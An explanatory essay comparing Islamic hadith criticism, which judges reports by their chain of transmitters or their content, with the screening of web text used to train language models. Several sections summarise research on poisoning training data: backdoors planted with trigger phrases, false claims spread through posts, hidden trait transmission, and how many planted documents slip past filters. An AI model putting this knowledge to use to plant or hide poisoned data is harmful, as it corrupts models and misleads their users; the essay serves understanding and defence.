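# Detecting fabricated documents by content and by origin: hadith criticism and the screening of AI training data

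## Two collections open to forgery: hadith and training data

A hadith is a report of something the Prophet Muhammad said, did or tacitly approved. Most Muslims treat hadiths as the chief guide to law and practice after the Quran, and most of the detailed rules of Islamic law derive from them. Muhammad died in 632, but the collections that Sunni Muslims trust most date from the ninth century. In the two hundred years between, people passed reports on by word of mouth and in private notebooks, and many of these reports were forged. Scholars developed a separate discipline, hadith criticism, to sort the genuine reports from the forged ones.

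A pretraining corpus is the text, mostly from the web, on which developers first train a language model, the kind of program behind AI chatbots. It is too large for anyone to read in full, and some of it comes from pages that anyone can write on, so developers have a sorting problem too. Some documents may be poisoned, meaning someone planted them to change how the model behaves, and a growing share are synthetic, meaning a machine wrote them.

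Hadith scholars and AI developers can both examine where a document came from or what it says. Hadith scholars use transmitter criticism to judge a report by the honesty, accuracy and contacts of the people who passed it on, and content criticism to judge whether its meaning is possible and fits established knowledge. AI developers can use a provenance check to test where a document came from, who could have altered it and whether it has changed, or a content screen to accept or reject it on its text alone. Muslim scholars have long disputed how far judging a text can replace knowing its origin, and AI developers have recently begun to dispute it too.

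### The parts of a hadith

A hadith has two parts. The isnad, or chain, lists the people who passed the report on, and the matn, or text, is the wording of the report itself. The historian Jonathan Brown (2008), in *How We Know Early Ḥadīth Critics Did Matn Criticism*, discusses a short one:

- Chain: Salih ibn Muhammad, from Salim, from Ibn Umar, from Umar, from the Prophet.
- Text: "Whoever has been greedy, burn his booty."

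Greed here means keeping more than a fair share of the spoils of war. Umar was the second caliph, or ruler of the Muslim community after the Prophet. Ibn Umar was his son and Salim his grandson. Salih, who transmitted the report from Salim, died around 760. Several ninth-century collectors recorded it, and one, al-Tirmidhi, remarked that it had only this chain. It therefore lacked corroboration, which is support from other chains that do not depend on the same person. A critic who doubted the report could ask whether Salih had a good memory and really heard it from Salim, or whether the Prophet is likely to have given such an order.

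### Who forged hadiths, and why

A saying of the Prophet could settle an argument, so people had a reason to invent sayings that supported their side. Brown (2021), in *Authenticating Hadith and the History of Hadith Criticism*, places the heyday of forgery in the first four centuries of Islam. Forgery grew quickly once the Companions, the Muslims who had known Muhammad, had died.

Political and sectarian conflict produced a great many forgeries. When Ali, the fourth caliph, fought Mu'awiya, the governor of Syria, Ali's supporters circulated a saying in which the Prophet told Muslims to kill Mu'awiya if they saw him in the pulpit. Mu'awiya's side replied with sayings that likened him to a prophet. There are also stories that Mu'awiya systematically encouraged forgery, though Brown points out that Mu'awiya's opponents may have invented them.

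Lawyers also forged hadith. During an eighth-century debate over whether Muslims might wear trousers instead of robes, a hadith appeared in which the Prophet recommends trousers for their modesty. One early jurist admitted that when his circle reached an opinion by reasoning, "we made it into a hadith".

Other forgers wanted to make people better. Abu Isma invented hadiths on the merits of reading particular chapters of the Quran because he thought people had become too absorbed in legal scholarship and the Prophet's biography. Ghulam Khalil, a saint so popular in Baghdad that the markets shut on the day he died, said that he and others had forged hadiths to soften people's hearts. Such forgeries are hard to detect from the text alone because they contain little that a Muslim reader would object to. Street storytellers were less subtle, attributing Jewish, Christian and Persian lore to the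 Prophet. In one of their tales, he meets a great-grandson of Satan who has been alive since the days of Cain and Abel.

Some false hadiths came about without anyone setting out to forge them. The transmitter Ibn Uyayna, for example, admitted adding a fourth misfortune to a list of three, and he no longer knew which one was his.

People also forged chains, and Brown thinks this was arguably more common than forging texts. Amr ibn Ubayd, a theologian of the rationalist Mu'tazilite school, wanted to use a hadith that his opponents already accepted as authentic. He had no chain of his own for it, so he invented one, giving a genuine text a false origin. In another case, a notebook of invented hadiths in praise of reason passed through three more people, each of whom supplied new chains, so a later reader could find four apparently separate lines of transmission for the same inventions.

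Research on people who plant text in training data describes fewer motives. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) considers attackers who want the model to repeat a claim, story or recommendation to its users, which is roughly what Ali's and Mu'awiya's partisans wanted from a hadith. It also considers attackers who want to damage the model, for instance by making it respond to certain phrases with nonsense.

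### How a web page becomes training text

A web page goes through several steps before a model is trained on it. The technical report *Olmo 3* (2025), on a family of open language models, gives counts for most of these steps.

Collecting training data begins with a crawl, in which a program visits web pages and saves a copy of each. The Olmo 3 developers took 104 snapshots from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, with a cut-off at the end of 2024. That gave them 252.6 billion documents. According to Graf and colleagues, Common Crawl supplies 97% of the available documents in Dolma 3, the data collection behind Olmo 3, while Wikipedia supplies 0.067%.

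Next, software extracts each page's main text, leaving out code and menus. Rule-based filters then discard pages from blocklisted spam and adult sites, pages that are too short or too long, and pages with too many symbols, too much repetition or stock spam phrases. A language filter keeps only the English documents. Together these filters removed 84.6% of the pool and left 38.8 billion documents. Only the blocklist depends on who published a page.

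Rules like these cannot reliably remove well-formed text with little content. *FLUX* (2026), a paper on preparing web data, explains that developers typically need a classifier for this, meaning a model that scores each document. Olmo 3's quality classifier learned from positive examples (chatbot instructions and conversations, and plain-language explanations) and negative examples (a sample of general web text). A document that resembles a helpful answer can therefore score high even if it is false.

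Developers also remove duplicates, but at different stages. The pipelines in *Olmo 3* and *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) do it before the quality classifier, while the one in *MoganBert-TR* (2026), for a Turkish model, does it last. Deleting exact copies reduced Olmo 3's pool to 12.8 billion documents, and deleting near-copies and repeated passages reduced it to 9.7 billion. From each cluster of near-copies, the developers kept the version with the latest crawl date. A hadith critic would want to keep all the versions and compare them to find out who changed a report, but the developers wanted to avoid training on the same text repeatedly. *Olmo 3* acknowledges that the number of copies is a weak sign of quality, and that deletion removes this sign.

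The last step is mixing, in which developers decide how much of each kind of text to include. The Olmo 3 team sorted the web documents into 24 topics and 20 quality tiers, trained many small trial models on different mixtures, and used the results to set the proportions. They also repeated the best-scoring documents, in one example dropping the lowest-scoring 40% of the data and using the top 5% seven times. A planted document with a high enough score could therefore enter training more than once. Graf and colleagues estimate that some planted web comments survive the filtering.

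### Four kinds of suspect document

A document can be suspect for quite different reasons, and a test that works against one kind may be useless against another.

Some documents simply state a falsehood. During the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts reported that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 arsonists. The police had actually taken some form of legal action against 183 people and charged 24 over fires allegedly lit on purpose. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained models on the posts and then prompted them for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires. The models produced claims of arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected versions of the posts and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Ten of the twelve prompts did not mention arson. The models could still repeat the claim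 about arrests when they no longer reproduced the inflated number.

Other documents contain a trigger, such as a particular phrase, and are meant to plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the trigger is present. Ordinary testing can therefore miss it. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and planted a backdoor that made them produce gibberish. At every size, 250 documents were enough, although they made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. The attack failed with 100 documents. Such a document need not contain a false statement, because it need not make any claim.

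Some documents look innocent and still change the model trained on them. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le, Chua and colleagues (2026) gave one model a trait, such as a liking for owls, and had it write only sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers acquired the trait, even though they had rigorously removed references to it. This happened only when the two models had the same base model or closely matched ones.

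Researchers dispute how general the effect is. Cloud and colleagues prove mathematically that it arises in neural networks under broad conditions. Nature Asia, summarising the study, notes that the traits were simple and the mechanism is unclear, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a method of further training that needs relatively little computation. By contrast, *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes earlier work by Draganov and colleagues in which a bias crossed between different model families, and a wide range of filters failed to remove it reliably. The same paper shows that fairly simple numerical summaries of the text can reveal the signal, so text that looks innocent to a reader is not necessarily undetectable.

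Lastly, a machine-written document may be true. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled 5.1 million web pages and estimated that by August 2026 about 24% of crawlable pages contained text that a language model had written or edited. The share was 11.6% on the best-connected sites and 27.5% on the least connected. A dentist who uses a chatbot to edit a page of opening hours adds to that figure without misleading anyone. Screening for quality can also conflict with screening out synthetic text, since Olmo 3's quality classifier used chatbot conversations as examples of good writing.

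The categories overlap, of course. A machine could have written the posts about arson.

### Wording, meaning and error rates

In a footnote to the 2008 article, Brown distinguishes two ways of judging a document by its text. A critic may object to the wording of one version of a hadith because it differs from a better-established version, even though the two mean the same thing. The tenth-century critic al-Daraqutni did this. A critic may also object to the meaning, as most people would if a man swore he had seen a herd of flying elephants, an example from Brown's later essay. Brown uses the term "content criticism" only for objections to meaning.

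The same distinction applies to training data. Rules that count symbols or repeated lines test wording, as do rules that use perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. Fluent, ordinary text has low perplexity. The filter in *JoyAI-LLM Flash* tests meaning, because it scores documents for factual accuracy, among other things. "The capital of France is Berlin", a sentence of the kind Tian and Rizoiu used in another experiment, is well worded, so a screen needs some geographical information from outside the sentence to reject it.

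Every screen misses some bad documents and rejects some good ones. Recall is the share of bad documents it catches, and the false-alarm rate is the share of good documents it rejects. Suppose a collection holds 10,000 documents, 100 of them forged, and a screen rejects 80 of the forgeries along with 495 of the 9,900 genuine documents. Its recall is 80% and its false-alarm rate is 5%, but only about one in seven of the 575 rejected documents is a forgery, and that proportion falls as forgeries get rarer.

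Real figures can be much worse than this. Visokay and colleagues tried one detector of machine-written text that had a recall of about 15% on languages other than English. A false-alarm rate of 1% would discard up to 97 million good documents from Olmo 3's 9.7 billion web documents. Recall of 80% would leave 50 out of 250 planted documents, which is fewer than the number that was too small for the attack to work in Souly and colleagues' experiments, but an attacker could plant more. Nobody can calculate the recall or false-alarm rate of hadith critics, because there is no independent list of what the Prophet said.

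### What the critic wants to know

A major difference between the two fields is that hadith critics ask whether Muhammad said something, while model developers ask what a document will do to a model. A true or wise saying fails the hadith critic's test if it came from someone else. Muslim jurists use "Necessities render the forbidden permissible" as a working principle, but Brown lists it among the sayings wrongly attributed to Muhammad. The number sequences in the experiment by Cloud and colleagues came from an identified source and stated nothing false, but they still changed the second model.

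Most people who wrote honest training text never meant it as testimony. The less connected sites in Visokay and colleagues' sample include those of a Swedish rabbit breeder, a dog-walking service in Louisville and a pizza restaurant. A novel is full of untrue statements, but no sensible developer would remove it for that reason. *Grading the Narrators* (Raja 2026) adapts hadith method, including the grading of transmitters, to AI systems that pass claims from one program to the next. Its framework also leaves out creative writing, where there is no fact of the matter to transmit, and covers only claims that someone could in principle check against a body of evidence.

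## The view that the chain decides: hadith transmitter criticism

Early Sunni hadith scholars tried to establish whether Muhammad had said something by investigating the people who claimed to have passed it on. Ibn al-Mubarak, who died in 797, called the chain of transmitters part of the religion, because without it "whoever wished could say what he wanted". Muslim ibn al-Hajjaj, who compiled one of the two most trusted Sunni collections, recorded the remark in *Sahih Muslim Introduction 32*. The jurist al-Shafi'i compared people who seek knowledge without asking where it comes from to someone who gathers wood at night and may be carrying a viper in the bundle.

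These scholars distrusted the alternative, which was to accept or reject a report according to whether it seemed reasonable. As Brown describes their view, the rationalist Mu'tazilites glorified human reason, while jurists who relied on legal reasoning kept or dropped hadiths to suit their own opinions. What seems reasonable also varies with time and place. Brown imagines a student in 1990 who claims to have a small device containing any piece of music or information imaginable. The professor would have called the student delusional. The difficulty is greater with a prophet, since Muslims believed that God had told Muhammad about the distant past and the future. A critic could not dismiss a report merely because an ordinary person could not have known its contents.

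A reasonable text also does not show who said it. The eleventh-century scholar Ibn Abd al-Barr remarked that many hadiths have a weak chain but a correct meaning. A chain gives the critic more to check, because it names people who lived in particular towns, died in particular years and reported other things. Scholars who disagree about whether a man met his teacher can at least look for dates, while those who disagree about whether a saying is worthy of the Prophet may never settle it.

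### Five questions about a chain

According to Ibn Sirin, who died in 729, nobody asked about chains until civil war broke out, probably the war of 680–692. People then began to demand names so they could ignore hadiths from heretics. By the late eighth century, critics had developed this demand into a procedure. Ibn Hajar, a fifteenth-century scholar, lists the requirements for a sound report in *Nukhbat al-Fikr*. The chain must be continuous, and every transmitter must be upright and accurate. The report must also have no hidden defect and must not be anomalous (contradict a more reliable version).

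A critic could start by looking for gaps in the chain of transmitters. A visitor once asked Ibn al-Mubarak about a report that recommends praying and fasting on behalf of one's parents. Ibn al-Mubarak asked who had transmitted it. The visitor said that Shihab ibn Khirash had it from al-Hajjaj ibn Dinar, and Ibn al-Mubarak called both men trustworthy. But al-Hajjaj had cited the Prophet directly, and Ibn al-Mubarak said that between those two lay a wilderness that would kill any animal trying to cross it, meaning that the chain was missing transmitters. He did not object to the report's sentiment, only to attributing its words to the Prophet, and he added that nobody disputed giving charity on a parent's behalf.

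Establishing whether each teacher and student in the chain had met was harder. Critics compared the teacher's date of death with the student's age and asked whether both had been in the same place. They also noted how the student had phrased the link. A transmitter who said "I heard" was claiming direct contact, while one who said only "from" might have left somebody out. Muslim accepted "from" if the two were contemporaries and had probably met, but others wanted proof of at least one meeting. Shu'ba, an eighth-century critic, went further and worked out that his teacher Qatada had heard only three hadiths from Abu al-Aliya.

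Critics also asked whether each transmitter was honest and accurate, and in practice accuracy counted for more. Isma'il ibn Ulayya once got so drunk that people had to carry him home on a donkey, but critics accepted his hadiths because he transmitted them reliably. They also accepted hadiths from people they considered heretics. One critic said a Shi'ite transmitter would rather fall from the sky than misrepresent half a word. But critics did not tolerate lying about hadith. Al-Shadhakuni was reputed to have the best memory of his time, but they excluded him because he altered hadiths to fit the occasion.

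To measure accuracy, a critic collected everything a transmitter had reported from each teacher and checked whether the teacher's other students had reported the same things. Critics could therefore rate people who had died long before. In the early tenth century, Ibn Abi Hatim listed eight ratings, from "reliable" down to "liar". Reports from a "weak" transmitter could only be used to support other reports, and reports from a liar could not be used.

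The ratings still depended on judgement. Malik, a leading jurist of Medina, had a personal feud with the Prophet's biographer Ibn Ishaq and considered him highly unreliable, while Shu'ba considered him impeccable. Later scholars generally let criticism outweigh praise if the critic had given a reason, but they discounted criticism from a transmitter's known enemies.

Critics did not question the reliability of the Companions. By about 900, Sunnis held that every Companion was upright. They based this on the Quran and on hadiths, but there was also a practical reason, since the first critics had lived too late to test the Companions. The belief that all Companions were upright gave people a reason to claim that rank. In the early 1200s a man in India named Ratan claimed to have known the Prophet, who had died six centuries earlier. Al-Dhahabi, a fourteenth-century critic, wrote a short treatise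 calling him a liar.

Even a good transmitter makes mistakes, and a forger can attach a new saying to a respected chain, so critics also looked for corroboration. The tenth-century critic Ibn Hibban explained how, using a report that Hammad ibn Salama transmitted from Ayyub, from Ibn Sirin, from the Companion Abu Hurayra, from the Prophet. In his example, none of Ayyub's other students knows the report. The critic first asks whether several of Hammad's students transmit it, to confirm that Hammad really said it. The critic then asks in turn whether anyone reliable besides Ayyub had it from Ibn Sirin, whether anyone besides Ibn Sirin had it from Abu Hurayra, and whether any other Companion had it from the Prophet. A single yes gives the report some basis. If every answer is no, and the report contradicts what is known from these teachers, Ibn Hibban concludes that the lone transmitter forged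 it.

Critics made exceptions for transmitters with outstanding records. The report that the Prophet entered Mecca wearing a mail helmet came only through Malik, who heard it from al-Zuhri, who heard it from Anas. Critics accepted it because Malik and al-Zuhri knew so many hadiths that they were the most likely people to have heard a rare one.

A chain could look perfect and still contain a hidden defect. Critics looked for such defects by comparing every version of a report. Al-Daraqutni did this with a report in Muslim's collection about how believers will see God on the Day of Judgement. He concluded that the words came from Ibn Abi Layla, one of the Successors (the generation after the Companions), and that a transmitter had mistakenly credited them to the Prophet.

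### How a report gets its grade

A report that meets every requirement is sound. Below that come fair, weak and forged. Since a sound report has to pass on every point, one bad link lowers the grade of the whole chain, however good the other links are. Hasan (1996), in *An Introduction to the Science of Hadith*, gives an example:

- Chain: Muhammad ibn Mus'ab, from al-Awza'i, from Shaddad Abu Ammar, from Umm al-Fadl.
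- Text: Umm al-Fadl dreams that a piece of the Prophet's body lands in her lap. The Prophet explains that his daughter Fatima will have a son, whom Umm al-Fadl will hold. Later he weeps over the boy, al-Husayn, because the angel Gabriel has told him that Muslims will kill the child.

Al-Hakim, who died in 1014, declared this report sound by the standards of al-Bukhari and Muslim, the two most respected collectors. Al-Dhahabi instead graded it broken and weak because of two faults in the chain. Umm al-Fadl was above criticism because she had known the Prophet, but Shaddad had never met her, so someone was missing between them. At the other end of the chain, Muhammad ibn Mus'ab was a weak transmitter. A modern historian might well be suspicious of how neatly the prophecy fits the killing of al-Husayn by an army at Karbala in 680, but neither of al-Dhahabi's objections concerns the prophecy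 itself.

Corroboration could make up for some of these defects. If a reliable student of al-Awza'i had transmitted the same report, the weakness of Muhammad ibn Mus'ab would matter much less, but the gap between Shaddad and Umm al-Fadl would remain. To compensate for that gap, a critic would need another route to Umm al-Fadl or a similar report from a different Companion.

The supporting chains also have to be independent. Suppose two chains each have a one-in-five chance of being wrong. If they are independent, the chance that both are wrong is one in twenty-five, but if both depend on the same unreliable person, it stays close to one in five. Hadith critics understood this problem, though they did not calculate it. Hasan describes how al-Khatib al-Baghdadi, an eleventh-century critic, examined a report that no marriage is valid without the guardian's consent. Two famous scholars, Shu'ba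 and Sufyan al-Thawri, transmitted it from Abu Ishaq, from Abu Burda, from the Prophet. Abu Burda was a Successor, so this chain has a gap. Three other students of Abu Ishaq filled the gap with a Companion, Abu Musa. Al-Khatib argued that the two famous scholars had heard the report together at one sitting, while the other three had heard it on different occasions. He accepted the fuller chain, although some of its transmitters were less reliable.

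Later scholars were often more lenient. Seven leading early critics, al-Bukhari among them, dismissed versions of the saying "I am the city of knowledge and ʿAlī is its gate" as baseless. Ibn Hajar and others considered the versions together and graded the saying fair. Brown points out that later scholars often found such extra versions in books that early critics had compiled to expose weak transmitters. Ali's supporters had a motive to circulate a saying like this, so its many poor chains may show only that it was popular.

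The grade required also depended on what the report was for. Ibn Hanbal, a ninth-century jurist, said he was strict about chains when a hadith concerned what is permitted or forbidden, and lax when it concerned the virtues of good deeds. Pious forgers like Ghulam Khalil preferred to write about those virtues.

### Defects in the chain and in the text

Ibn al-Salah (d. 1245) wrote what became the standard manual of hadith criticism, and Hasan draws on it for his own classification of defects. A gap can occur only in the chain, but most other defects can also affect the text.

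| Defect | What went wrong | Where | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken | A transmitter is missing | Chain | Shaddad never met Umm al-Fadl |
| Anomalous | A reliable transmitter contradicts better evidence | Either | Many people reported that the Prophet lay on his right side before the dawn prayer; one reported that he told others to do it |
| Interpolated | A transmitter added something | Mostly the text | Abu Hurayra's advice to wash thoroughly became part of a saying of the Prophet |
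| Inverted | Two elements changed places | Either | The right hand does not know what the left hand gives to charity, instead of the reverse |
| Inconsistent | Versions conflict and none is clearly better | Either | Rafi' ibn Khadij's reports on renting out land |
| Hidden defect | The report looks sound until a critic compares versions | Either | Ibn Abi Layla's words about seeing God |

Inversion can affect whole chains. When al-Bukhari visited Baghdad, local scholars tested him by having ten men each present him with ten hadiths, all with the wrong chains attached. He rejected all one hundred and then recited each one with its proper chain.

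The reports on renting land show how an honest transmitter can mislead. In some versions Rafi' says that the Prophet banned the practice outright, and in another that he banned renting for a share of the crop. Rafi' reportedly saw nothing wrong with renting for gold or silver. Another Companion, Zayd ibn Thabit, explained that Rafi' had heard only the end of a sentence. The Prophet had told two men who came to him with a dispute that if this was how things stood between them, they should not rent out their farms. Ibn Hanbal rejected Rafi's reports as inconsistent, especially because in a well-established hadith the Prophet lets Jewish farmers at Khaybar work the land for half the produce.

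In each of these cases, critics could find a fault in the text by comparing it with other versions, without having to decide whether the Prophet was likely to have said such a thing.

### Forged chains

An obvious objection is that anyone who can invent a saying can also invent the list of names that makes up its chain. Amr ibn Ubayd invented a chain for a genuine hadith, and three people in succession invented chains for the notebook in praise of reason.

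Transmitters could also conceal a source without inventing one. A student who missed part of a lesson might get the hadiths from a classmate and later say "the teacher said". Others left out an informant because critics considered that person unreliable. In the worst form, a transmitter removed a weak name from between two good ones, so that the chain appeared to contain only reliable people. Shu'ba called concealment "the brother of lying", and Ibn Hajar named 152 people who had practised it. Critics usually accepted hadiths from habitual concealers only if they explicitly said "I heard", a rule that works against people who are evasive but unwilling to lie.

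By the tenth century, collectors prized short chains because they brought them closer to the Prophet, and this encouraged forgery. Al-Tabarani, who was born in 873, had a hadith with only three people between himself and the Prophet. One was the Companion Anas, who died in 711, so the other two had to bridge the more than 150 years between Anas's death and al-Tabarani's birth. No other scholar transmitted anything from the man who gave al-Tabarani the hadith.

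Joseph Schacht, a twentieth-century historian of Islamic law, made the much broader charge that chains "grew backwards", as Reinhart (2010) explains in *Juynbolliana, Gradualism, the Big Bang, and Hadîth Study in the Twenty-First Century*. As the Prophet's authority increased, people took sayings once attributed to a Companion or a Successor and extended their chains back to him. If one chain for a saying stops at al-Hasan al-Basri, who died in 728, and another continues to Muhammad, the shorter one is probably older. On this view, an impressive chain can be a sign of later improvement. A follower of Schacht could read the marriage report this way and conclude that Abu Musa's name was added later to complete the chain.

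Schacht also drew attention to the common link, the earliest person at whom the different chains of a report meet. One example is the first hadith in al-Bukhari's collection, which states that actions depend on intentions. The Prophet said it to Umar, Umar to Alqama, Alqama to Muhammad ibn Ibrahim, and Muhammad to Yahya ibn Sa'id. Each was the only transmitter at his stage. Yahya, the common link, passed it on to many students. Traditional critics grade the report sound because all four men were trustworthy. Schacht concluded that the common link had forged such reports.

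The Dutch scholar G. H. A. Juynboll developed this idea far more rigorously. He charted the chains in the six main Sunni collections and found the same shape nearly everywhere, with a single line in the early generations that fans out later. In his view the common link gave the hadith its wording, though the idea might be older. When a late collection contained a chain that bypassed the common link, he suspected that someone had added it to make the report look better supported. He also thought that transmitters invented informants. In his account, al-A'mash, an authority in the Iraqi city of Kufa, seems to have created two who supposedly lived to well over a hundred, which shortened his chains.

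The single lines are awkward for a method that gives so much weight to corroboration. According to the report on intentions, Umar repeated the saying from the pulpit, presumably to a congregation, yet only Alqama passed it on. Traditional scholars knew how rare early corroboration was. When some Mu'tazilites demanded two transmitters at every stage, Ibn Hibban accused them of trying to destroy the Prophet's entire legacy. Reinhart considers the possibility that nobody thought it necessary to ask a second Companion, but notes that a few hadiths do have several early witnesses, so people evidently had no objection to collecting them.

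### Replies to the sceptics

Defenders of the tradition can answer that hadith critics already knew that chains were sometimes extended back to the Prophet. If most good transmitters attributed a saying to a Companion, critics treated even a strong chain back to the Prophet as a mistake, and al-Daraqutni judged some chains in Muslim's collection to be mistaken in this way. Muslim scholars also called the common link the pivot and compiled reference works around it, one of which Juynboll relied on for his charts. But a critic could detect an improved chain only if the older version survived for comparison.

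Early collections show that scholars did not improve every chain they could have. By one count, Malik's law book contains 1,726 reports, and 898 of them stop at a Companion or a Successor rather than reaching the Prophet. Schacht's supporters can also cite these figures, since they would expect an eighth-century book to contain chains that had not yet been extended.

Harald Motzki, a German historian, tested the chains in another early law collection, by Abd al-Razzaq al-San'ani, who died in 826. Motzki found that the material from each of Abd al-Razzaq's main teachers had a distinct character. Of the material from Sufyan al-Thawri, 19% was al-Thawri's own opinion, compared with 1% for two other teachers. Abd al-Razzaq also admitted when he was unsure of a source. Someone inventing attributions would be unlikely to produce this pattern. Two generations further back, Motzki examined 200 legal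 answers by Ata, who died in 732, and found that only three even hinted at the Prophet. A forger who wanted to give Ata's rulings more authority would surely have mentioned the Prophet more often. But this also suggests that lawyers of Ata's time seldom relied on hadiths from the Prophet, which fits Schacht's view that the body of reports grew later.

Motzki concluded that chains are "in principle, reliable", except perhaps those from the time when people first began to use them. He argued that scholars would have abandoned the system if it had not worked. This argument is rather weak, because a chain that impressed opponents in a debate would have been useful whether or not it was true.

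Reinhart objects to the word "forgery" for much of what Juynboll describes. Stories about the Prophet circulated for decades before anyone expected a chain of transmitters. A teacher who had always known a saying, and who believed that religious knowledge must come from the Prophet, could work out in fairly good faith who must have passed it on. This reasoning does not make the chain a record of what happened, but it explains the chain without a vast conspiracy of liars, which was the least plausible part of Schacht's theory.

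The two camps are now closer than this history suggests. Even scholars who share Motzki's approach agree that the common link probably shaped the wording of a hadith, and both sides think that historians can sometimes trace a report to the end of the first Islamic century, around 720. Muhammad had died almost ninety years earlier. For most of that period a typical chain has only one name in each generation, and checking the later transmitters cannot corroborate those first links. Juynboll was willing to say that certain hadiths looked older than that, but he regarded this as an experienced reader's judgement that the chains could not prove.

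## The view that the text decides: rationalists and the written marks of forgery

Someone once asked al-Jubba'i, a leading theologian of the rationalist Mu'tazilite school who died around 915, to judge two hadiths with the same chain. In one, the Prophet forbids a woman to marry her aunt's husband. In the other, Adam and Moses argue about the expulsion from Paradise, and Adam wins by saying that nobody can blame him for a sin that God had willed. Al-Jubba'i accepted the first and rejected the second. When the questioner asked how he could treat identical chains differently, he replied that the Quran, the consensus of Muslims and reason all showed the second to be false, so it could not be the words of the Prophet.

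Brown found this story in a book by a writer who died in 1437, more than five hundred years after al-Jubba'i, so the conversation may never have happened. It still clearly shows the school's belief that good transmitters can pass on an impossible report, and that the critic should then trust the Quran and reason over the chain. But what the school considered impossible depended a good deal on its theology. The Mu'tazilites believed that people have free will, so Adam's excuse offended them. Most Sunnis, who believe that God decrees human acts, accept the report.

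### Why reason came before the chain

According to *Ibn Qutayba's response to the Mu'tazilite* (Gani, 2016), the Mu'tazilites held that the senses and reason give people knowledge directly, while knowledge from a report depends on whoever passes it on. They made an exception for reports with so many transmitters that error or collusion was impossible. The Quran met this standard, but very few hadiths did. When a hadith known from a handful of people clashed with the Quran or with reason, they gave precedence to the Quran or reason as the more certain source.

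A transmitter's good record does not help much when he reports something impossible. If he makes one mistake in every hundred reports, he is probably right when he says that a merchant visited Medina, but a report that something impossible happened must be one of his mistakes.

The essayist al-Jahiz, who died in the late 860s, argued that religion depends on reason, because without it nobody could tell a true prophet from a pretender. People have to use reason to judge that Muhammad was a prophet before they have any motive to obey hadiths about him, so it would be odd to stop using it when they assess the hadiths.

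Al-Nazzam, who died around 840, took a more extreme position. He gave no weight to the number of chains a hadith had. He also thought that rational proof could "abrogate" a transmitted report, a term Muslim scholars normally used for one revelation replacing another. Brown takes this remark from Ibn Qutayba, who was not a neutral source, since he wrote a book defending hadiths against the rationalists.

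Al-Nazzam also attacked the Companion Abu Hurayra, whom later hadith critics would not have questioned. Abu Hurayra taught that anyone in a state of major ritual impurity at dawn cannot fast that day. Two of the Prophet's widows, Aisha and Umm Salama, said that the Prophet had fasted in that state. Abu Hurayra then deferred to them and explained that he had heard the rule from another Companion, al-Fadl, not directly from the Prophet. Al-Nazzam complained that Abu Hurayra had cited a dead man as his witness and had let people think he had heard the Prophet say it. This complaint is about the report's origin, but the problem came to light because two texts conflicted. Ibn Qutayba answered that Abu Hurayra had spent more than three years with the Prophet, though he conceded that both Umar and Aisha had criticised him.

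If agreement with reason decides whether a hadith is genuine, it is hard to see what anyone could learn from one. Al-Balkhi, a Mu'tazilite who died in 931, largely accepted this. He required hadiths to agree with the Quran, with accepted practice and with the principles of God's justice and oneness. He recognised that a hadith about God's justice or oneness could only reinforce what reason already dictated. Hadith scholars made the same point in a story about Amr ibn Ubayd, the theologian who had invented a chain. On hearing a hadith he dislikes, Amr declares that he would reject it even if he heard it from the Prophet. If God himself said it, he would reply that "this was not part of the covenant". Amr's enemies told this story, but the difficulty is real, because someone who tests every report against existing beliefs will also reject a true report that ought to change them.

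Content tests are also much better at rejecting reports than at confirming them. Al-Nazzam's method would have let through most of Ghulam Khalil's pious inventions. Reason is also no help in choosing between two sensible rules. Marrying an aunt's husband is not irrational, so al-Jubba'i must have had other grounds for accepting the hadith that forbids it. Where reason gave no answer, the Mu'tazilites went back to counting transmitters. According to Gani, al-Jubba'i required legal hadiths to have two transmitters at every stage, and al-Balkhi set a similar requirement, which he compared to the rules for witnesses in court.

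The rationalist position still has supporters. Mohammed (2026) discusses recent works that treat reason as the principal criterion for judging hadith.

### Comparing hadiths with the Quran

The Mu'tazilites supported their method with a hadith in which the Prophet tells Muslims to compare any report about him with the Quran and accept it only if the two agree. Al-Jahiz cited a version in which the Prophet also warns that lies will spread after his death.

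Sunni hadith scholars rejected it. Brown lists twelve who did, from Ibn Mahdi (d. 814) to al-Sakhawi (d. 1497). Some objected that the chain had a gap, others that every version was weak, and others that a heretic had made it up. Brown thinks they also objected to the instruction itself, because it conflicted with their view of what hadiths were for. They believed that a hadith could modify or even replace a ruling in the Quran.

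The punishment for adultery shows how much was at stake. The Quran prescribes flogging and does not mention stoning, but in well-known hadiths the Prophet has adulterers stoned. The Mu'tazilites presented this as a contradiction. They were especially struck by a hadith in which he announces stoning and exile "on the basis of God's Book", since neither penalty is in the Quran. Ibn Qutayba replied that "God's Book" here means God's ruling. A Muslim who followed the instruction to compare reports with the Quran would probably have to reject the hadiths about stoning, whereas most hadith scholars thought these hadiths qualified the verse. Some Sunnis accepted a version of the instruction that added "and my sunna" (the Prophet's practice) after "the Quran". This removes most of the threat to hadiths because it makes established ones part of the standard.

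A critic could also argue that the instruction fails its own test. The Quran (59:7) commands believers to take whatever the Messenger gives them, and it does not tell them to compare it with anything first. A Mu'tazilite could answer that the verse covers only what the Messenger really gave, which is what is in dispute. The Mu'tazilites did not strictly need this hadith, since their argument from certainty leads to the same rule.

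### How the rules reached Sunni scholars

The earliest known list of content rules comes from Isa ibn Aban, a judge who died in 836. He belonged to the Hanafi school of law, which hadith scholars criticised for relying too much on its own reasoning. Al-Jassas, a tenth-century Hanafi, preserved long extracts from his book. Isa claimed that the first Muslims had rejected a report with few transmitters if it contradicted the Quran or established practice, or if it described an event that more people would have reported had it happened. He held that the critic's reasoning, not the chain of transmitters, should have the final say on a report.

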